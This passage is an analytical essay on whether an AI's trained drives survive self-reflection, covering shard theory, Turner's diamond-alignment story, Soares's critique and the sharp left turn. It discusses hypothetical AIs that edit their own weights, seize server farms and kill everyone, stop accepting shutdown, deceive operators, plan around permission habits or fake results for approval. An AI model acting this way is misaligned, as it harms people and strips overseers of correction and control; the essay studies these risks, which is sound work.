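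That is a fair reason to distrust such reports, but it doesn't show that the preferences are missing. A better test would be whether a model acts on them when it has the chance to change itself. Even if a model did, people's second-order preferences vary a great deal, and its training text includes plenty of writing by people who were proud of their cruelty. Developers then train the model further with rewards, which could strengthen some of these preferences and weaken others. So the objection doesn't establish that reflection would be safe, but it does mean that the outcome depends on which second-order preferences a model has. Yudkowsky and Soares can't settle that by pointing to evolution.

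### What has to stay fixed during a change

The discussion so far has assumed that the values used to judge a change stay the same during the judgment. Elija Perrier examines this assumption in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), a paper that was still under review. He argues that whatever part of a system carries out a modification must stay unmodified at least until the modification is done. A person can change many habits, but he relies on a brain and body that stay stable while he does it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, does not change the background it uses for its proofs.

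This supports Yudkowsky and Soares up to a point. An agent can't step outside all of its values at once and choose new ones, because the choice has to be based on something that is already fixed. But the fixed part could be a suite of tests that the developers run, rather than a set of values inside the agent.

Nor does it have to be the same part every time. Perrier is most interested in systems that can also rewrite the tests by which they tell their own features apart. He writes U for the update, D for those tests and R for the system's description of itself, and treats each as an operation on the system's state. (His U has nothing to do with utility.) An operation X is stable under the update if the order of the two makes no difference, so that

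UX = XU.

He shows that if the update changes the tests (UD ≠ DU) and the self-description is built from those tests, then UR ≠ RU, except in special cases where the differences cancel out. In other words, updating the system and then asking it to describe itself gives a different result from updating its old description.

Suppose an AI wants to reduce suffering, and recognizes suffering by a slow test that looks at many signs of distress. It switches to a faster test that mostly counts complaints, and approves of the change because it wants to reduce suffering and the faster test lets it help more people. Later it revises its plans using the new test, and begins to neglect people who suffer quietly. When asked whether it still cares about suffering, it checks and truthfully says that it does, because it no longer has the old test, which would have revealed the neglect.

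Perrier's result concerns whether a system's account of itself stays accurate. It doesn't show which way the system's values will drift, or that they will drift far. Bostrom's rule gives an agent a reason to guard against such drift, for instance by keeping a copy of the old test and comparing its results with those of the new one. But the agent has to see the danger before it makes the change, and switching to a faster test for the same thing doesn't look like a change of goal.

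## Which drives survive reflection

An agent that judges changes to itself by its present drives will usually keep them. That is enough to predict the outcome for an agent with one drive, but a newly trained model has several, and a change that serves one may weaken another. Which drives survive therefore depends heavily on which ones determine the model's choices. If the humanlike drives usually survive reflection, premise 4 is false of such models. In the autumn of 2022, Alex Turner and Nate Soares debated this using the imagined case of an AI whose developers train it to care about diamonds.

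### Shard theory

Turner and Pope's shard theory is an account of how reinforcement learning gives brains and neural networks their values. Suppose a baby has a reflex to drink any juice it sees in front of it. One day it happens to turn around, sees juice and drinks. The reward strengthens both the reflex and whatever made the baby turn around. After many such episodes, the baby turns towards juice it believes is behind it but can't see, and what began as a reflex now influences its plans.

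A *shard* is a learned influence of this kind that is active in certain contexts. Shard theorists say, metaphorically, that shards "bid" for plans. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to act on plans like those that led to juice before. When several shards are active at once, their influences add up or cancel.

In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Pope said that a person's values lie in which plans occur to them and how they rank those plans. Someone working out how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. But planning also involves things nobody would call values, such as being quicker in one programming language than in another. Pope separates the two partly by what a person would want to keep. You might happily take a pill that made you better at JavaScript than at Python, but you would refuse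 one that made you a worse person. He thinks this attitude is shaped by other people's approval and by a person's preferences about their own preferences. If so, reflection helps determine what counts as a value.

Critics complain that shard theory is least developed on the points that matter most to this dispute. Ngo has said that it isn't really a theory, and that its advocates are so keen to rebut the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they neglect how rational agents could emerge from collections of shards. A commenter on Turner's diamond story similarly objected that the theory starts with reflexes and ends with something like little rational agents bargaining inside one head, with almost no account of how the first leads to the second. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

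### A diamond-loving AI

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) tells a story in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that still cares about diamonds once it is far smarter than people. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the question of what humans value. The AI kills everyone, but he still counts the story as a success because the AI makes a great many diamonds. He meant to show that nothing obvious blocks this outcome, not to forecast it.

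The AI first learns to predict what it will see and hear, and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this training, it has a concept of a diamond. Its developers then reward it for approaching a diamond, and penalize it for approaching what they put there when they swap the diamond for a sapphire, some other white shiny object, or five chairs. The concept of a diamond separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones, so gradient descent builds something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it", which is the beginning of a diamond shard.

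The developers then set harder tasks, such as winning at chess or solving a maze, and put a diamond at the end of each, so every reward strengthens the diamond shard. The AI also develops a drive for power, because having more options and resources helps with most tasks. It comes to value playing games and, to some extent, reward itself. Its drive for human approval stays weak because few of its rewards depend on pleasing people.

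At some point the AI begins to model itself. Turner gives the example of wanting pretzels only when he is near some, and being about to walk past a bag on his way out of the house. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he'll leave without eating any. An AI that is still learning to predict its own future has the same reason to learn which situations activate which shards, and how further training will change them.

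This gives the AI an alignment problem of its own. Further training may keep strengthening its taste for power at the expense of diamonds, or a new situation might bring out a different mixture of drives. An AI that mostly cares about diamonds expects either change to result in fewer of them, so it avoids plans that would weaken that care. In the story, it can protect itself by reading and editing its own weights, testing each update on an isolated copy, skipping changes it doesn't understand, and going back to an older version of itself if something goes wrong. Turner admits that knowing about the danger may not be enough. He has sometimes told himself not to open a web page because it would change what he cared about, and then opened it.

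### The values handshake

Once the AI has seized the world's server farms and has no rivals, it can take its time redesigning itself. Its shards still interfere with one another. For example, it might stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more far away. Both the shard for acquiring diamonds and the shard for seeing them would do better under a single policy of collecting the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards. As with money pumps, this waste gives the agent a reason to change.

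In the *values handshake*, an agent's shards bargain with one another. The bargain turns drives that were each active only in certain situations into a single utility function that applies everywhere and that the AI does not want to revise. Diamonds dominate this function because the shards that pushed hardest for them received the most reward during training.

In practice, the shards would bargain as the AI compared possible policies, with each shard pushing for or against a policy according to its predicted results. Turner describes the bargain as one among the shards active at the time, a condition his critics later used in their objections.

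He also left several questions open. One was how to make sure the diamond shard connects with the AI's picture of itself well enough that other shards can't remove it. He thought this would be harder to study than how the shard forms, and would probably need a better theory of how values develop. Another was what happens when the AI's concepts change. For instance, an AI that has thought of itself as a robot might discover that it runs on many computers at once, so that being "near" a diamond no longer has a clear meaning.

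### Soares's objection

In a short critique from October 2022, Soares doubted that the AI would acquire a clean diamond shard at all. He expected a collection of cravings for glittering things, stylishly cut stones and being close to diamonds. He also expected that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think. If the developers added tasks that require thinking, he expected the rewards to also strengthen drives that aren't specific to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

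Soares thinks the plan fails once the AI starts to reflect. He argues that the outcome is very sensitive to how the AI resolves its conflicts, and gives two human examples. Most people care about others enough that they probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some of them could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about himself might decide to care about people he can't see, or he might equally decide that the people in front of him matter as little as the people under the bomb. Either decision would remove the inconsistency, so removing it doesn't favour the kinder one.

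In the other example, a person greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels slightly uneasy about it. You can't infer that the enjoyment will survive reflection just because it is stronger, and many people would hope that it doesn't. If a drive's strength in everyday life doesn't predict whether it survives, then Turner's training can show at most that the AI cares a lot about diamonds *before* it reflects. Soares saw nothing in the story to explain why reflection should settle on diamonds in particular, when the AI also has several drives related to thinking.

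He also objected that the original diamond problem, which people at his institute posed, was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. They hoped that solving it, even in an unrealistically simplified setting, would teach people how to aim a mind at a target. Building an AI that made some diamonds and spent the rest of its resources on other interests wouldn't teach them that. Turner agreed that he hadn't solved that problem and thought it a bad one to work on. In a December 2022 note, he added that getting an agent to settle on a single quantity such as diamonds seemed to him extremely hard and unnatural. The two therefore agreed that Turner's AI would probably end up with mixed values.

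### Turner's answer

Turner's main reply was that the diamond drive itself influences the reflection. Suppose an AI that chooses mostly by how many diamonds each option leads to considers adopting a utility function that would lead it to make none. It will foresee a world without diamonds and reject that function. Turner thought this argument was strong, but he granted that reflection seemed sensitive in some ways, and he called for a mathematical theory of coalitions among values.

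Turner also disputed what the mocking example shows. He argued that a drive's loudness is still evidence that it will survive reflection, because people are more likely to endorse something they enjoy and often do than something they don't, even though exceptions are easy to find. The enjoyment of mocking people would lose for an easily understood reason, which is that it conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, and these are powerful in most people and active in many situations. He concluded that a drive can be lost when it conflicts with other strong drives, and rejected the broader lesson that anything can disappear for obscure reasons.

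The drive to make diamonds doesn't conflict with the AI's other drives in that way. Making diamonds uses energy that could go towards making staples, but no drive in the story is against making diamonds. Turner expected drives that compete only for resources to gain from trade, with each kind of comet going to the use it suits best. He didn't mind if the AI also ended up caring about understanding the world.

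Turner's reply works if the diamond drive is strong when the AI settles its values, as he says himself. Soares hadn't explained why an AI with a strong diamond drive would approve a future without diamonds. But Turner hadn't shown that a drive that is strong in mazes and chess games would still be strong when the AI is thinking about what to become, and others in the discussion pressed him on that.

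### The drives that do the reflecting

One commenter offered a third view, arguing that the AI's settled values will mostly reflect the one or few shards most closely connected to the machinery of reflection, rather than an average of all its shards weighted by strength. On this view, a drive to do science or gain power has a great advantage, because the AI's planning developed around such drives and the AI uses that planning to reflect.

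The commenter used ice cream as an example. Seeing it gives you an urge to eat it, but you don't conclude that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. When you plan your life, you treat the urge as a fact about yourself, and perhaps take a route home that avoids the shop. The worry is that an AI might treat its safety habits the same way. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of asking permission before it deletes a file. The habit is active when the model is about to delete something, but may have little influence when the model is considering how to design its successor. The model would then see the habit as a craving that interrupts good work, and conclude that it should plan around the habit or leave it out.

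An invented example shows how far this could change the outcome. Suppose an AI's drives towards diamonds, knowledge and human approval have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in its ordinary work. While it reflects, the knowledge drive is fully active, but the diamond drive is at a fifth of its usual level and the approval drive is at a tenth. Their effective strengths are then 0.1 for diamonds, 0.3 for knowledge and 0.02 for approval, so knowledge has about 71% of the total, diamonds 24% and approval 5%. The settlement is now mostly about knowledge, even though nobody has changed the AI's drives.

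In Turner's story the diamond drive is active in most situations, which would protect it. He also notes that a sufficiently weak shard might have no connection to the AI's planning. So his account is compatible with the commenter's view, at least for weak drives, and a safety habit that developers add late in training might well be weak. Turner thinks that in people, too, it is socially easy to silence the parts of yourself that have no sophisticated argument behind them, though he sees no reason why wanting to relax or to avoid spiders should need one.

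Another reply is that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could train the AI in it, which makes the problem look more tractable. They could have the AI think about its own aims and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. It is then an empirical question how much training in mazes would strengthen the diamond drive during reflection. But the AI might learn to state the conclusion without adopting it, which is a familiar problem with rewarding what a model says about itself.

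The bargain also assumes that the AI knows what its drives are. In the AXRP interview, Pope doubted that we can expect deep learning systems to have good introspective awareness. He said that ChatGPT is very often completely wrong when asked how it thinks, although its answers are still evidence about how it thinks. Turner's AI can check its guesses against its own weights and activations, which is a great advantage over human self-reflection. A model that began to reorganize its values before it could do this would have only its own reports to go on, and might strike a bargain between drives it doesn't have.

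### Dividing a hundred units

So far "strong" has meant little more than "likely to get its way". Even if everyone agreed on the strengths, what each drive received would depend on how the agent turned strengths into a policy. To illustrate, suppose that an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between diamonds, knowledge and approval, with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from before. (All the numbers are invented.) It chooses amounts *d*, *k* and *a* that add up to 100 and maximize

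U = 0.5·v(d) + 0.3·v(k) + 0.2·v(a),

where v(x) is how much good *x* units do for a drive.

If every unit adds as much value as the last, then v(x) = x. Moving a unit from knowledge to diamonds lowers U by 0.3 and raises it by 0.5, so the AI keeps moving units until diamonds have all 100. The other drives are still in U, but under the bargain they get nothing, like the cake-lover with the smaller weight in Ngo's example.

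Now suppose that each extra unit does less good than the one before, as with v(x) = ln x. An extra unit is then worth 0.5/d to the diamond drive, 0.3/k to the knowledge drive and 0.2/a to the approval drive. The best division makes these three values equal, with 50 units for diamonds, 30 for knowledge and 20 for approval.

Bargaining theory offers another rule. John Nash proposed that parties to a bargain should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would have without an agreement. If the drives would all get nothing without an agreement, the AI maximizes d × k × a and gives each drive a third, whatever their weights. If the AI uses the weights as exponents and maximizes d^0.5 × k^0.3 × a^0.2, the split is 50, 30 and 20 again, because the logarithm of that product is the logarithmic version of U.

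| Rule | Diamonds | Knowledge | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear value | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, square-root value | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Weighted sum, logarithmic value | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Nash bargain, equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Nash bargain, diamonds can seize 60 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| In proportion to weight, cut-off at 0.25 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |

The row in which diamonds can seize 60 units is based on a danger Turner mentions, an "internal coup" in which some shards push to rewrite the agent quickly in their own favour. Suppose the diamond drive could secure 60 units this way, with the other 40 lost in the process. It then gains only from what it gets above 60, so the best bargain gives it 60 plus a third of the remaining 40. A drive's share therefore depends partly on what would happen without an agreement, and a small drive that is active only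 in certain situations would be badly placed to stage a coup or resist one.

The last row follows Turner's guess that a drive's share is roughly proportional to its strength once it is above some cut-off. Below the cut-off, the rest of the agent doesn't endorse the drive, and it has almost no effect. He suspects that his urge to avoid spiders is below it. He didn't say where the cut-off is. The table places it just above the weight of the drive towards approval, which therefore gets no share.

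Turner's preference for many drives over few depends on a rule of this sort. He argues that the more drives take part in the bargaining, the greater the chance that some of them match our interests. In support, he says he would much rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it. Someone who valued every unit equally would take the gamble.

His training plan seems to push the AI the other way. To keep the AI from settling for a few diamonds, the developers offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five, rewarding it for taking the gamble and penalizing it for playing safe. If the value of *x* diamonds is x^c and the AI starts with none, it prefers the gamble when ½ × 5^c is more than 2^c, which requires *c* above about 0.76. If all its drives had a *c* that high, the AI would give diamonds at least 87 of the 100 units and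 approval no more than 2. An AI that already has diamonds might take the gamble with a lower *c*, and its other drives might have different curves. Still, training an AI to want more of one thing can also make it give less to everything else it cares about.

Some drives don't need resources. Honesty, for example, mostly rules out certain ways of getting them. Treating it as one more term in a sum of drives that compete for resources misdescribes it, and an agent that did so would lie whenever the resources gained were worth more to it than the honesty lost.

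### Many drives that agree with each other

John Wentworth, commenting on Turner's story, doubted that a mixture of drives would produce mixed behaviour, because a group of closely related shards with enough of the total weight would control what the agent does. For example, an AI might have weak cravings for shiny things, cut stones and whatever makes visitors gasp, and a stronger desire for real diamonds. Glass would satisfy all the cravings, and together they might outweigh the desire for diamonds. Adding more drives helps only if they differ in the right ways, and Wentworth expected proxies to fail together, because a situation that wrongly triggers one is likely to trigger the rest.

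He traced the danger to mistakes in the rewards. If the developers sometimes reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake, a shard for things that look like diamonds will earn reward in a few cases where the shard for real diamonds doesn't. Wentworth expected small advantages like this to compound, with a shard's weight growing exponentially with how well it matches the rewards. Pope thought that gradient descent would instead keep many shards with slightly different interpretations of "diamond", so the AI would prefer some diamonds to others, such as polished ones to rough slabs. Turner also leaned towards thinking that mistakes affect a shard's strength less sharply, but conceded that if Wentworth was right, fewer drives would be active during the handshake and the settled utility function might contain fewer terms.

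Small differences in timing can decide which drive survives, which is an example of premise 3. If the AI comes to endorse its care for diamonds before it notices the gaps in its rewards, it can decline to exploit them to keep its values as they are. If it notices the gaps first, exploiting them may strengthen the wrong shard until that shard takes over. Wentworth thought that declining would require an advanced ability to steer one's own training and so would come late. Others, including Turner, thought the AI might need to do little more than keep pursuing diamonds.

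They also disagreed about how much it matters if the surviving values are slightly off. Turner remarked that two people can disagree about whether they like coffee without becoming bitter enemies. Wentworth replied that liking coffee isn't a preference about how the whole world should be, so it seldom brings people into conflict. Turner then imagined two people with the same values, except that one of them objects to other people drinking coffee. He still doubted they would become bitter enemies, and thought the objection might be outweighed by the rest of that person's values. Wentworth had also pointed to Yudkowsky's argument that a future shaped by human values minus boredom would be a dystopia, perhaps one good moment repeated forever.

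Pope takes the missing-boredom problem seriously and sees it as a reason to give AIs values by a process as similar as possible to the human one. In the AXRP interview he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it has none of the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. A painter's copy partly matches the original even in respects that nobody thought to measure. Pope would likewise rather have a partial match than none on any aspects of human values that nobody has identified. This is some reason to expect that an AI given values this way would have drives that contain more of what people care about, but it doesn't show how the AI would weigh them when it reflects.

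### Preferences that never lead to action

A drive can also fail to survive reflection because it never had much effect on behavior. *Shard narcissism as delusion of unembededness* (2026), an essay about people that its author labels speculative, describes someone with immigrant parents who wants to learn the family's language but doesn't make time for it when a perfect opportunity comes up. The wish is sincere but has no effect on what they do. Borrowing from the historian Christopher Lasch, the essay explains that choosing anything means giving up the alternatives, and that nobody can act on a wish for both a thing and everything they would have to give up for it.

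If AIs can have such preferences, loudness is harder to use as evidence. A model might speak warmly and often about human welfare while that concern moved none of its decisions. In shard theory's terms, the concern would hardly be a shard at all and would have no influence during the handshake. Reflection might remove the preference or, more hopefully, turn it into one the model acts on. The essay allows that people can improve in the same way.

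Another of its examples is closer to Soares's point. Someone works long hours and wants professional success, sex and a lasting relationship. They go on about one date a month through an app. They are looking for a relationship, but their wish for sex, which is easier to satisfy, keeps taking over the search. According to the essay, there is probably no fact about what this person really wants. Reflection could turn them into different coherent people, depending on how it resolved the conflict. This is the sensitivity that premise 3 describes, but the example doesn't support premise 4, because the person's possible futures all look familiar.

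### Experiments that could tell the views apart

Turner, Soares and the commenter who stressed the reflecting drives make different predictions, which researchers could test on models far weaker than the AI in the story. The researchers could train models to have two or three drives, and measure each drive's strength by the trade-offs the models make in ordinary tasks. Each model would then choose the training data for its successor, whose trade-offs would be measured in the same way. If Turner is right, a drive's strength in ordinary tasks should predict how much the successor cares about it, at least for drives above the cut-off. If Soares is right, models that differ only in their random starting weights should often have very different successors, and the strongest drive should lose to a weaker one more often than its strength suggests.

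The commenter's view could be tested by comparing two groups of AIs. Both would receive the same rewards for choosing diamonds in mazes, but only one would also receive rewards for choosing diamonds when planning its own future. If both groups produced successors that cared equally about diamonds, the context of reflection would matter less than the commenter thinks. A large difference would suggest that safety habits developers instil only through everyday tasks might not survive reflection.

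Two other tests are relevant to the table above. Researchers could offer a model choices between certain and risky amounts of something it likes. Its choices would show how much it values each additional amount, and so whether a weighted sum would leave its smaller drives with anything. Researchers could also offer it a trade in which a strong drive gains a little and a weak one loses everything, which would show whether the weak drive has a veto. They would have to repeat both tests while the model was planning changes to itself, since it might weigh its drives differently then.

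Another commenter on Soares's critique proposed doing this on a large scale by training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, some to like diamonds and others bananas or chairs, then deleting or freezing particular shards to see what happened to the rest. The commenter added that if researchers keep selecting the AIs that seem to care most about diamonds, they may be selecting the best liars, so they would need reliable ways to inspect a network's internal workings. Turner has since made a little progress on the early part of the story, reporting evidence that a small network trained to solve mazes has several shards for different situations, though that network doesn't reflect on anything.

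People disagree about how far results from small models would carry over to larger ones. Turner expects today's smaller networks late in training to behave much like a larger one early in training, and cites a finding that networks of different designs learn to classify images in a similar order. One commenter suspected that the order of learning matters less in very large networks, because each training step changes them so little. If so, a diamond shard that forms early might have no lasting advantage. A later critic accepted shard theory as a description of current networks but doubted that it would hold for smarter ones. A more capable system might become consistent enough to maximize whichever goals had become dominant, or might come to pursue reward itself.

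## The sharp left turn: consolidation during a jump in capability

Which drives survive reflection would matter much less if developers could watch the process and retrain the model whenever they disliked the result. Premise 5 is that they won't be able to, because the agent will be beyond correction by then. The usual reason for believing this is Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn.

### Soares's prediction

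To illustrate this, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that its operators describe in English. It learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which the company hopes will make it accept shutdown. It also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, which the company hopes will limit its side effects. It answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to fields far from its training. In those fields it still follows one lesson, not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, but it is no longer willing to be shut down and starts deceiving its operators when that is useful.

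Soares's explanation is that clear thinking helps with every kind of task. A model does worse if it misjudges how much weight a bridge will bear or how long a program will run, so training on either task strengthens some of the same skills. Soares calls good capabilities an "attractor well" because many kinds of training lead into it. But the well leaves open what the agent uses its abilities for. Training an agent to succeed at almost any task pushes it towards accurate probabilities and towards the actions with the highest expected utility, but no comparably strong force pushes its utility function towards what people want.

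The same asymmetry holds after training. Like the cheesecake AI, a model will correct mistaken predictions because they make its plans fail, but it has no such reason to correct its goals.

Soares also thinks that an AI tends to lose some of the habits developers most want as it becomes more competent. An agent can't achieve much once somebody has switched it off, so an agent that plans well will keep finding reasons to avoid shutdown. He expects it to lose a trained habit of accepting shutdown, much as people stop making mistakes in sums when they learn arithmetic properly. This is a good reason to worry about habits of restraint, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to lose a liking for people or an interest in new things, which interfere with fewer plans.

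He presents this as a summary of his view and doesn't claim to have argued for it fully. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but that doesn't mean a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be more likely to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He admits that this leaves sceptics with little that could change their minds before it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his own mind, as might seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he can't say in advance which thresholds.

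Soares says little in his essay about how a bundle of drives would become a new goal during the turn. In *Sharp Left Turn*, a reviewer of the essay suggests a mechanism. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together more or less pursue some goals. Heuristics that are better at long-term planning earn more reward, so each training step makes the whole network a little more like them. The change might also be abrupt, as in grokking. Either way, the resulting coherent agent stores its goals differently from the heuristics it replaces, and the pressure towards coherence doesn't preserve the heuristics' goals.

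On this account, gradient descent consolidates the drives. Unlike the AI in Turner's diamond story, the agent never gets to judge the result. But the new agent still has to earn at least as much reward as the old collection of drives did, and it develops from parts of that collection, so its goals would probably have some connection to the old drives, though not necessarily the one the developers hoped for. The reviewer, who admits to not having worked on the problem, gives no reason to expect the goals to be completely unrelated.

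### The prediction in three claims

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and two colleagues split the prediction into parts that people can dispute separately. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), they identify three main claims:

1. Capabilities will generalize far. An AI system will perform well in many domains for which nobody optimized it.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
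3. People won't be able to intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

They treat two further claims as optional: that the system's abilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time, and that this generalization will be sudden. So a left turn need not be sharp. People could fail to intervene because the change is too fast to notice, because nobody is paying attention, or because they notice it but can't work out what to do in time.

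Krakovna and her colleagues suggest that capabilities could generalize far if much of the AI's learning happens outside training. An AI might write documents for itself, or get access to a memory that grows until it reaches some critical point. It might come across an explanation of how to reason step by step, and afterwards do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's. Developers who had tested it only on a day's thinking would know little about what it would conclude after a week's.

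A sudden change could come from removing a bottleneck. Suppose a model is improving steadily at programming, persuasion and planning, but doesn't understand that it is an AI in training or how its developers use it. Once it learns this, it can use this knowledge in its plans, and all three abilities become much more useful to it at once.

These mechanisms concern abilities. Whether alignment would fail at the same time (claim 2) depends on how a jump in ability affects the drives a model already has. The jump could change the concepts that define a drive or the options the model has for satisfying it.

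### When new concepts leave a drive undefined

An *ontological shift* is a change in the concepts an agent uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum description of the world, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world, so it can't make plans until it has translated the goal into quantum terms.

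Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since a new theory of physics doesn't change those inputs. De Blanc rejects this because people want an agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal is defined by a signal may manipulate the signal.

His alternative is to translate the goal systematically. An agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looks for a mapping φ that gives, for each place in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each place in the old one. He also looks for a mapping φ⁻¹ in the other direction. Let T₀ be the old model's prediction of what happens when the agent takes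 a step, and T₁ the new model's. A good pair of mappings makes

φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁.

If the agent translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, it should end up roughly where the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent sees. De Blanc scores each pair of translations by how far off its predictions are, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and a program searches for the pair with the lowest score.

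The value of a new place *s* is then the average value of the old places it corresponds to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t),

where the sum runs over the old places *t*. The table gives de Blanc's mapping and his result for the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The last column uses the same mapping for a goal he didn't consider, standing in the second place from the left.

| New place | Corresponds to old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old place 2 |
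|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right-hand end still wants it. The other agent now half-wants the middle of the corridor, a place that wasn't in its old model. It may have liked place 2 because that was one step from the left end, or because it was two steps from the right end. Those reasons would favor different places in the new corridor, but the mapping can't reflect them because it compares only the structure of the two models.

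De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the program found different mappings depending on its random starting values, and he reports the best of ten runs. An agent that translated its drives in a similar way could therefore end up with different goals by chance, as we would expect from premise 3.

A model's drive towards approval could run into the same difficulty. Suppose that in training, approval meant that the user seemed pleased with the answer. A more capable model might distinguish a user's passing reaction from her settled opinion, and both from what she would think if she knew everything the model knows. It might also see that it can change all three. The old drive partly matches each of them.

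New concepts don't always disrupt drives this much. People still wanted warm houses after learning that heat is the movement of molecules, because they kept the everyday concept alongside the scientific one. Ngo expects even a superintelligence to describe the world at many levels, so drives whose objects are clear at some level should survive fairly well. A drive for approval is at more risk, because a model that learns more about people learns that approval is several different things.

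### When new options separate things that went together

A jump in ability can also expose a drive's flaws without changing any concepts. Consider a model that cares about really helping people and about their approval. It gives approval a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

w × approval + (1 − w) × help.

The table gives invented values for some options. The last two become available only when the model is much more capable.

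| Option | Help | Approval | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless answer | 1 | 1 | From the start |
| A careful answer | 4 | 4 | From the start |
| Proof that the user's whole project rests on a mistake | 9 | 2 | After the jump |
| A convincing fake breakthrough | 0 | 8 | After the jump |

Before the jump, every value of *w* leads to the careful answer, so the developers can't use training to learn or set *w*. After the jump, the proof scores 9 − 7w and the fake scores 8w, which are equal when *w* is 0.6. A model with *w* at 0.59 now tells the user the truth and one with *w* at 0.61 invents the breakthrough, so neither gives the careful answer any more.

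The model's drives don't change in this example, so it can go wrong without any reflection. But a model that notices the conflict also has a reason to settle it, so premise 2 applies. It would settle the conflict using a weight that its training never fixed, when its choices mattered most. Agents usually protect their goals, but that doesn't help, because a model with *w* at 0.61 would protect that value.

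Developers could include such conflicts in training, which is the obvious remedy for those they can foresee. But raters can reward the proof and penalize the fake only if they can tell the two apart.

### The comparison with evolution

Soares's main evidence that such a jump happens, and that values fail to keep up with it, is the human species. People far surpassed other animals on measures such as how fast they can fly and how much cargo they can carry, and they reached the Moon without first being bred for rocket engineering over generations. Yet they kept the desires that natural selection gave them, even after they learned about genes.

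Pope replies that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of genes. By his estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could pass knowledge on through culture, some of what they learned began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 of it survives, culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

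So the jump happened because evolution had been discarding almost everything brains learned. AI developers put most of their computation into a single large training run, rather than training a model for billions of steps, deleting it, and then making one small adjustment to the design. Pope says that to repeat what went wrong in evolution, they would have to build a second learning process inside the first, with an objective that doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times the resources of the process that built it, and never interfere. He considers this an obviously dangerous design.

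He also disputes that people's indifference to their genes shows what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. People who grow up today learn from rewards and surprises in today's world, so they are a new training run rather than a system trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. This weakens the analogy for a model whose weights stay fixed after release. It does less to weaken the analogy for a model that keeps learning in use, because the new environment trains that model as it trains people.

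Pope's point about the cause of the human jump is convincing and removes much of the reason to expect a jump of that size, though it doesn't rule out a jump from some other cause. The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI's abilities will come mostly from training. In a follow-up essay, Soares imagines a conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, warning that he may be misrepresenting Hebbar's views. The imagined Hebbar argues that every training step teaches the AI a little about both how to pursue goals and which goals to pursue. If the developers' objective were exactly right, enough training would make the AI both capable and good. Soares replies that he expects many of the gains in ability to come from elsewhere, as people get much of their ability from textbooks and not from their genes, and those gains wouldn't teach the AI which goals to pursue.

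### Pope's own routes to a fast jump

Pope himself describes two ways AI progress might speed up sharply. AIs could contribute to AI research, with the speedup coming around the time their contributions overtake people's. Or AIs could gather new data for themselves, for instance by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can.

He expects alignment techniques to survive the first of these. He lists eight techniques, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better choices of model size, more efficient use of memory, and models that look things up in a database. He expects no catastrophic clash between any technique and any advance, except for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, though some combinations would need ordinary engineering work. He suggests that anyone could test this by picking one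 item at random from each list and checking whether the advance makes the technique work less well.

There are 88 such pairs, and a good result on most of them would be useful. But most of the advances on the list are modest. Soares is worried about much more changing at once, as it would if AIs were inventing new kinds of networks and new ways to train them.

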